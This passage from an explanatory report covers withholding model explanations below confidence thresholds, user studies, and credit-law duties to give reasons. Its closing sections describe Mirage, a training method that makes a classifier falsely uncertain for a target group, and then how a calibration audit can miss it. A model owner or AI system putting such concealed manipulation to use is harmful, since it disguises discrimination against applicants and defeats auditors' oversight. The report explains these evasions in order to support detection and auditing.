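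Rejections usually take more features to explain than classifications do, since the score has to stay within two limits instead of one. This was true on seven of the ten datasets that Fernandes and Rocha tested. The table shows the average number of features for four of them.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Explanation of a classification | Explanation of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
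| Pima, diabetes | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Spambase, e-mails | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 784 | 253 | 533 |

The rejection figures for Pima and MNIST come from only three cases each, while those for Spambase come from hundreds. A list of 44 conditions is a proof that an auditor can check, but few users would read it.

MINABRO takes less than 6 milliseconds per rejected case on nine datasets and 167 milliseconds on MNIST. On the heart-disease data, its explanations averaged 6.8 features per rejection, while those from an older method that doesn't guarantee the minimum size averaged 6.6. This is puzzling because MINABRO's average could not be higher if both methods had explained the same cases correctly.

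### Explanations that lie on the threshold

The bank withheld B's explanation because the decision was close to a boundary. It instead offers a counterfactual, an income of 1.1, which lies on another boundary, between decisions the bank explains and those it does not. Retraining can make this counterfactual invalid, as it can the loan counterfactuals. If the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9, the model's confidence for an applicant with that income and B's other features is 0.89, and the applicant gets no explanation.

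A margin helps, since aiming for a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.9 raises the change in income from 0.6 to 0.97. But it doesn't help with cases just below the threshold, such as an applicant with a confidence of 0.89. If the bank refused to say why it withheld an explanation in cases this close, it would need a second threshold, perhaps at 0.85. It would then have to decide what to tell people just above that one, and each further threshold would create the same problem.

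The regress stops once the bank separates facts from advice. Software can establish exactly that B's confidence is 0.731 and that the rule requires 0.9, and it could do so just as exactly if B's confidence were 0.899. MINABRO's guarantees are equally firm for the current model. Only a claim about what would happen after a change, perhaps under a later model, needs a margin. The bank can always report its rule and the result of applying it, so it never has to withhold an explanation without telling the applicant why.

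### Explaining the confidence score

The system could also explain the model's confidence. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) search for a small change to the input that moves the confidence past a chosen level without changing the predicted class. In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a person in a service job earns less than $50,000. If the person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

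Their confidence score is the difference between the two class probabilities, so those figures correspond to probabilities of 0.79 and 0.65. On the same scale, B's confidence is 0.46, and a threshold of 0.9 in this report's terms becomes 0.8. Anyone who combines their method with an input threshold needs to convert one scale to the other.

Le and colleagues tested the explanations on 180 people, 90 for a model that predicted income and 90 for a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. Each set of 90 had three equal groups. One group saw no explanation, one saw a table of counterfactual examples, and one saw a graph of how the model's confidence varied with one feature. In each of ten questions, participants either chose which of three people the model would be most confident about or said that they lacked the information to decide. A correct answer earned 1 point and a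 wrong one lost 2.

Both the graph and the table improved understanding and trust compared with no explanation, for both the income model and the employee model. The graph was not significantly better than the table for understanding (p = 0.13 and 0.86). Trust and satisfaction were higher with the graph for the income model, but the differences for the employee model were not significant.

The control group, which received no explanation, was easy to outperform because it saw people's details and the predicted class but no confidence scores, and then had to answer questions about confidence. The other groups saw scores for the features that the questions varied. The gain therefore combines the effect of showing confidence with the effect of explaining it.

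Participants' comments also showed that where the employee data used numbers for categories, such as job levels, many people assumed a higher number meant higher confidence. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers about such features in the table group and 21 of 27 in the graph group. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions for future work, and more trust is not obviously a benefit when a model's prediction is uncertain.

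### How people react to a missing prediction

In none of the user studies covered here did researchers tell people that the system had withheld an explanation because the classifier's confidence was low. Even the football ratings collected for REX measured how much people agreed with explanations they saw. The most relevant evidence on withholding output comes from experiments that withheld predictions.

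In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians treated patients from written case descriptions. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

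The table covers only the conditions for which the system judged its prediction potentially harmful.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Simulations of reject options usually assume that people who get no prediction decide as they would without AI, and these clinicians did not.

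Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a one-time warning was apparently not enough. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no group had predictions missing without a message. The cases without AI always came first, so a change in behaviour over the survey could also have contributed.

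Experience with such tools may matter, since missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

The content of the message affects decisions too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that, in experiments with real conservation data, the accuracy of people's judgments changed significantly depending on whether they were told the AI's prediction and whether they were told that the system had deferred to them.

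Users still see the prediction when an explanation is withheld, so the effect may be weaker than when the prediction itself is withheld, or may take another form. A loan officer who sees reasons for applicant A's approval but none for applicant B's might take the missing explanation as a warning about B. If the bank withholds explanations for inputs below a confidence threshold, the officer is partly right, because the model is less sure about B. The officer would be wrong if the explanation were missing only because repeated SHAP runs disagreed.

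### Experiments that varied when explanations appeared

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted explanations to the model's confidence without removing them. With recommendations from an AI about as accurate as they were, 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In the adaptive condition, participants saw an explanation for only the AI's top answer when its confidence was above a threshold, and for its top two answers when it was below. For reviews, the threshold was the median confidence, about 89%.

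Adaptive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone, with p-values of 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for the logic questions. Explanations written by people did no better. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this did not raise their overall accuracy.

In the beer and law school tasks, explaining only the AI's preferred answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Each set of 50 reviews included eight wrong recommendations, and withholding explanations below the confidence threshold would have removed them from seven of those eight, along with 18 of the 42 correct ones. Bansal and colleagues did not test this. The people who saw only confidence scores did as well as the rest, which suggests that withholding explanations would not have hurt accuracy much. But they never saw any explanations,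 so they did not have to interpret why some were missing.

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse of an input threshold in *Less or More*. An assistant on a simulated smartwatch suggested actions such as opening an app. It showed its explanation automatically when confidence was low and hid it behind a button when confidence was high. The 44 participants also tried a version that always showed the same kind of explanation. They were less satisfied with the AI when using the adaptive version, and accepted about 6 percentage points fewer suggestions. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly. Thirty people complained about the extra effort of using the interface.

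The study did not score people's choices as right or wrong, so it isn't clear whether the lower acceptance was bad. People could also tap to see the hidden explanations, so the result reflects the inconvenience of tapping more than the effect of withholding explanations entirely. Still, designers have reason to expect some dissatisfaction with explanations that appear only some of the time.

The best evidence for withholding some explanations comes from a study that used a threshold on the user's trust instead of the model's confidence. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients with an AI's help. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. One group saw a supporting explanation only when trust was below 5, while the other groups either always saw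 explanations or never did.

When trust was low, the selective explanations reduced how often people rejected the AI's correct advice by 13% to 31% compared with no explanations. Showing explanations every time was less effective and made the doctors' decisions less accurate than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant exposure to misleading explanations made people distrust all of them. If so, withholding bad explanations could make the remaining ones more useful. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 other participants in each. The method also needs people to report their trust, because attempts to infer it from their behaviour did not work well.

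### A message for each cause

Given this evidence, the bank should not leave the explanation field blank or assume that a standard notice is neutral. The message should at least match the reason the explanation was withheld, because a loan officer should respond differently to different reasons.

| Applicant | Why there is no explanation | What the bank could tell the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
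| A | SHAP runs disagreed | The approval is clear, but the software could not rank the reasons reliably. |
| B | Confidence of 0.731, below the rule's 0.9 | The decision was close. The missing explanation is not further evidence against B. |
| C | Few similar customers | The bank has little data on applicants like this, so check the decision as well. |

B's message keeps the officer from counting the same uncertainty twice. The explanation was withheld because of the 0.731 confidence score, which the officer can already see, so its absence should not lower the officer's opinion of B any further.

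Applicant B might like to know that the approval was close, and applicant D needs to know what would lead to approval. Telling them what would have produced an explanation gives them neither piece of information. The law may also require the bank to give D reasons for the refusal, whatever its threshold.

The bank could test whether such messages work by randomly assigning loan officers to three groups. One group would see every explanation. For the other two, explanations below the threshold would be withheld, and only one of these groups would see a message giving the cause. The bank should count bad loans approved and good applicants refused separately, because the clinicians' overall accuracy fell only slightly while the share of patients who missed a treatment they needed rose by a third.

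## Credit, medicine and other settings where refusal matters most

The bank refused applicant D based on a prediction with a confidence of 0.818, so an input threshold of 0.9 would withhold the reasons. D has a legal right to reasons in both the United States and the European Union, and the rules make no exception for decisions based on uncertain predictions. Doctors, developers and auditors have no similar right under these rules, but developers and auditors often need explanations of uncertain predictions more than of confident ones, and doctors sometimes do too.

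### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the details in Regulation B. Under that regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A notice that the model's confidence was below 0.9 would tell the applicant even less, so it would very likely be insufficient too.

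The lender does not owe reasons for an approval, so under this rule it could withhold the explanations for A, B and C, but not for D.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help.

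The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing score. The table applies both methods to D, assuming that people who barely pass tend to have below-average incomes and good credit histories.

| | Income | History | Debt |
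|---|---|---|---|
| D's contribution to S | -1.0 | -0.2 | -0.3 |
| Average contribution, all applicants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D's shortfall | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average contribution, applicants who barely passed | -0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D's shortfall | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first method gives income as the main reason and the second gives credit history, and the bank may use either. The first method produces the same numbers as SHAP with the signs reversed, if SHAP replaces missing features with their averages. Neither method uses the model's confidence, and for a model like the bank's, both give exact results no matter how close the decision was.

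Regulation B is more tolerant than some quality thresholds because it accepts two different rankings of the same factors. It is stricter in that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a model refused someone mainly because of the branch where they applied, the bank would have to name the branch. A quality threshold trained on what loan officers find plausible would tend to block that explanation.

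The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these duties apply to algorithms. The withdrawn documents include a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the agency's sample notices. According to Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, a summary of the second, a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from giving proper reasons. In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

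A lender still owes D the same reasons as before, although the CFPB may be less likely to check them. Circular 2023-03, as published by Justia (2024), bases this duty on ECOA and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the abstract of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes only to other provisions.

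### Reasons for a refusal in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

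The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The assessment firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

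According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person assessed must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Disclosing the algorithm alone does not achieve this. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

D would have been approved with an income 0.75 higher. A target threshold of 0.9 requires a rise of 1.85, which would overstate the change D needed.

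If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The press release describes no similar procedure for explanations that a company considers unreliable.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it also applies when a loan officer refuses D based on the model's score.

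It is less clear when this right begins. The EU AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that only certain obligations moved and the Act's general date stayed the same. Article 86 both gives the affected person a right and obliges the lender to respond, so one could argue for either date. A cautious lender would treat the right as already in effect. The GDPR rights apply in either case. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22.

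### Whether the lender must withhold the decision too

A bank that has no reliable explanation for a refusal breaks the law whether it gives no reasons or inaccurate ones, so it seems the bank must not let the model refuse the application.

This argument is sound for refusals, but it covers fewer cases than it might seem to. If SHAP's sampling made the explanation unreliable, the lender can use more samples or, for a model with few features, calculate exact Shapley values. A lender that does neither is saving computing time, which is a poor excuse for giving an applicant no reasons.

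Sparse data do not prevent the bank from giving accurate reasons either. If the bank used the stricter loan model, which refuses C, it could truthfully name debt as the main reason, because Regulation B requires it to disclose the factors that the model scored, not to prove that they cause default. The decision itself is weak because there is little evidence about people like C, so the bank should review it whether or not it can explain the score.

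The argument applies fully when a model is so complex that reasonable attribution methods still disagree about the main reasons for its decision after plenty of computation. The bank could then send the application to a person or replace the model.

Human review takes time, and the bank has only 30 days. In the earlier example of 1,000 checked explanations, the moderate threshold withheld 300. If 40% of those were for refusals, loan officers would have 120 extra cases to review. Assuming refusals are typical, about 82 of the 120 explanations would have been sound, so most of the extra reviews would be unnecessary.

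Human review may not remove the duty to explain the model. The CFPB's commentary covers lenders that send applications with scores in a "gray band" to a person. If that person refuses the application, the reasons given must come from both the score and the personal assessment. Even if the loan officer decides without seeing the score, the lender might still have to give reasons based on it if the score sent the case to review.

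Under EU law, too, a decision can count as automated even when a person is formally involved. The CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. That case concerned a separate scoring company, but by similar reasoning, a bank whose officers nearly always followed the score would have trouble claiming that a person made the decision.

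The other option is a simpler model. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that, for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid models they cannot inspect unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. That is close to a ban, since this is very hard to prove. Rudin also disputes the common view that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

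A bank can build both kinds of model and compare them on its own data. If the complex model makes 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants and the simple one makes 110, the bank would weigh 10 extra mistakes against the 120 reviews. If the difference is that small, the simple model looks like the better choice for credit, because it gives every refused applicant an exact account of the score. However, it does not solve the problem of sparse data, since the bank's loan model is already simple and still extrapolates about C.

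### NIST's knowledge limits principle

Phillips and colleagues proposed four principles for explainable AI in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first three are that a system should give reasons for its output, that its users should understand them, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough.

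They illustrate two ways to exceed these limits with software that identifies birds. A user might submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the software's domain. Or the picture might show a bird but be too blurry to identify the species, so the software's confidence falls below an internal threshold. In both cases the software should not name a species and should tell the user why.

The principle applies to the answer, so it offers little support for showing a prediction and hiding only the explanation. With a threshold of 0.9, the loan model would not approve B by itself but would pass the case to an officer with a note that the decision was close. Phillips and colleagues regard such a message as itself an explanation, at least in the apple example.

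They do not recommend a particular threshold. A confidence test works better for the blurry bird than for the apple, because a model can be very confident about an unfamiliar input, as with the applicant in the extreme corner. A designer following the principle therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Doctors and misleading image highlights

A doctor usually makes the final decision when using a diagnostic tool, so the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions rarely apply. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, while AI systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices generally fall under Annex I. Whether to show or withhold an explanation therefore depends mostly on whether the explanation improves care.

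Phillips and colleagues give a similar example from face recognition. Software may help an examiner compare two faces by marking the useful parts, but an inaccurate explanation could lead to a wrong decision. In medicine, a misleading highlight can lead a doctor to accept a mistaken prediction. But a highlight in an absurd place, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray, can also alert the doctor to a mistake.

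An invented example shows what the balance depends on. Without highlights, a doctor catches 50% of the tool's mistakes. An odd-looking highlight raises this to 80%, and a reasonable-looking one lowers it to 30%. If r is the share of mistakes that come with an odd highlight, the doctor catches

0.8r + 0.3(1 - r)

of them. This is more than 50% only if r is above 0.4.

Correct predictions can have odd highlights too. Suppose 10% of them do, and the doctor wrongly overrules a fifth of those predictions. The table shows how highlights would change the number of correct decisions per 1,000 cases if 30% of uncertain predictions and 3% of confident ones are wrong.

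| Share of mistakes with an odd highlight (r) | Uncertain predictions | Confident predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +46 | -13 |
| 0.5 | +1 | -18 |
| 0.3 | -29 | -21 |

If most mistakes produce odd highlights, the tool should show highlights for uncertain predictions and withhold them for confident ones, because the uncertain group contains more mistakes to catch and fewer correct predictions to spoil. This is the reverse of an input threshold. If few mistakes produce odd highlights, highlights do the most harm in the uncertain group, and an input threshold makes sense. However, the table counts every mistake equally, even though missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

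A hospital can estimate r from past cases with known outcomes. The value of r may be low, because an odd highlight can be poor evidence of a mistake, as the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues suggest.

The hospital would also have to test how doctors respond when a highlight is missing. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study treated a missing prediction as information, and doctors might treat a missing highlight the same way. Showing every highlight is not clearly safe either, given how constant explanations affected the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study.

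### Developers and auditors

Phillips and colleagues note that developers may want explanations to debug a system or evaluate its training data, while regulators may want to know whether it meets legal requirements. An input threshold often removes the cases these people most need to see.

Suppose a software fault makes one branch enter every customer's debt as 2.0. A customer with an income of 1.5, an average history and an average debt should have a score S of 3.0 and a confidence of 0.953. With the faulty entry, S is 1.0 and the confidence is 0.731. The attribution gives debt a contribution of -2.0, which would lead a developer to the fault, especially if the same number appeared for everyone at the branch. A threshold of 0.8 would hide all of these attributions while leaving the normal ones visible.

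For C, the developer could compare the attributions from the two loan models. The attributions differ on whether income or debt matters more, so the developer would know to look for records of people with both a high income and heavy debt.

A threshold also gives auditors a biased sample. In the earlier example of two lending regions, the strict threshold allowed explanations for only 20 of the 200 applicants in the new region. An auditor who studied only those 20 would learn little about how the model treats the other 180.

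Uncertain explanations can also mislead experts. A developer who sees one noisy SHAP run might spend days investigating a feature that hardly matters. But a developer can run SHAP again, change the inputs or inspect the data, and most applicants can't do any of these.

The bank should therefore compute and store explanations for all its decisions, or at least for those it samples for audit, and apply any threshold only when it displays them. Each record should include the confidence, the threshold and the reason for any withholding. Phillips and colleagues warn that a large collection of explanations could reveal how a proprietary system works, but restricting access to the stored explanations would address this risk better than deleting them.

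### Discrimination disguised as uncertainty

A dishonest institution can also use a threshold as an excuse. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid certain customers without openly refusing them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review or demands extra documents, and many give up. Regulators then see few refusals. Earlier research considered outsiders who tamper with a system to make it abstain too often, but in this case the system's owner causes the abstentions.

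Regulation B's 30-day limit makes it harder for lenders in the United States to review an application indefinitely, but a lender may be able to avoid the limit by asking the applicant for missing information and setting a reasonable deadline. If the applicant does not reply, the lender has no further duty under the notice rule, so it never has to give reasons for a refusal. The applicant could object that the lender does not normally ask for that information.

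Rabanser and colleagues show how to produce the false uncertainty with a training method called Mirage. The owner chooses a target group and first trains an ordinary, calibrated model. Further training then pushes the model's confidence in the correct class for that group towards

ε + (1 - ε)/C,

where C is the number of classes and ε is a small number. Every other class gets (1 - ε)/C. Training for everyone else continues as usual. With two classes and an ε of 0.2, the correct class gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The correct class still has the higher probability, so an audit that checks only accuracy finds nothing.

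If the bank did this to people from A's district, the model's confidence in its prediction for A would fall from 0.953 to about 0.6. A rule that sends predictions with confidence below 0.8 to review would then delay A's loan. If the bank withheld only explanations, the same method could hide evidence, because people in the district would no longer see why the model made its decisions.

### How Confidential Guardian detects it

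Mirage measurably distorts the model's calibration. If the model's confidence for a group is 0.6 but 95% of its predictions for that group are correct, it is badly underconfident. Confidential Guardian checks for such gaps using a set of reference cases with known outcomes. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

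The lender may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor cannot simply trust the confidence scores it reports. Confidential Guardian therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The audit has three steps:

1. The lender commits to a model, which prevents it from switching models during the audit, and proves that each reference case's score came from that model.
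2. It proves that it put each case in the right bin.
3. It proves whether the gap in every bin is below a limit α that the auditor has set. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage and the audit on five datasets. In Credit, a loan repayment dataset, the target group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. In UTKFace, a set of photographs for predicting age, the target group was white men.

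| Dataset | Target group's share | Accuracy before and after Mirage | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.03 seconds |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 seconds |
| UTKFace, photographs | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds |
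| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
| Adult, census records | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose on every dataset. Proofs for 1,000 reference cases would take about 7 minutes on Credit and almost four days on UTKFace, so the method is practical for a typical lender's model but slow for large image models.

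The CIFAR-100 result probably makes detection look too easy. Changing the confidence of 1% of the images can change the ECE by at most 0.02, but the ECE rose by 0.116, so the extra training must also have disturbed the model's confidence in other images. A more careful owner could avoid that, and the ECE would barely change. The gap in each bin is a better signal, and step 3 uses it.

This gap can also be hidden when the same bin contains applicants about whom the model is rightly uncertain. Suppose a bin contains 50 targeted applicants with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 95%, and 50 ordinary applicants for whom 0.6 is correct. The bin's gap is 0.175. With 450 ordinary applicants, it is only 0.035. This probably explains the small gap on Adult, where the model was right about 76% of the target group and Mirage's target confidence was 0.55. An auditor who set α at 0.1 would catch the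 manipulation on Credit but miss it on Adult.

### What the audit can miss

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the reference cases must include enough people from the target group. In their tests, all of which used neural networks, detection became less reliable as they removed people from that group. An auditor who does not know which group to suspect could easily include too few of its members. Models can also be miscalibrated by accident, so failing the audit does not prove bad intent.

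A high threshold makes the manipulation harder to detect. If the bank reviews every case with confidence below 0.9, it only needs to lower its targets' confidence to 0.85. If the model is 95% accurate on those targets, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most 0.10, and any ordinary cases mixed in with them would shrink it. Rabanser and colleagues found that weaker manipulation was harder to detect but also separated the targets less cleanly from everyone else. A bank that mainly wanted to discourage a group might accept this less precise targeting.

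The audit also covers only the reference cases. The bank would have to prove separately that it used the same model for real applicants, and the calibration test does not show how the bank treats people once they are under review.

A bank could even make its model uncertain without making it miscalibrated. Suppose rent payments predict repayment very well for people with short credit histories, and the bank deliberately leaves them out of the model. The model might then assign a confidence of about 0.6 to its predictions for all these applicants and be right about 60% of the time. It would pass the audit because its confidence matches its accuracy, even though the bank caused the uncertainty. The same pattern can arise unintentionally, as with the group differences in coverage described earlier. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare how often each group goes to review and test whether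 better data would reduce the difference.

Such a comparison now carries less legal weight in the United States. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), explains that the CFPB's 2026 rule removed liability under ECOA for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Mirage's training code would be such evidence, but an auditor who sees only a calibration gap does not have the code. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for NCLC, reports that two organisations sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. NCLC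 and the Legal Defense Fund represent them.
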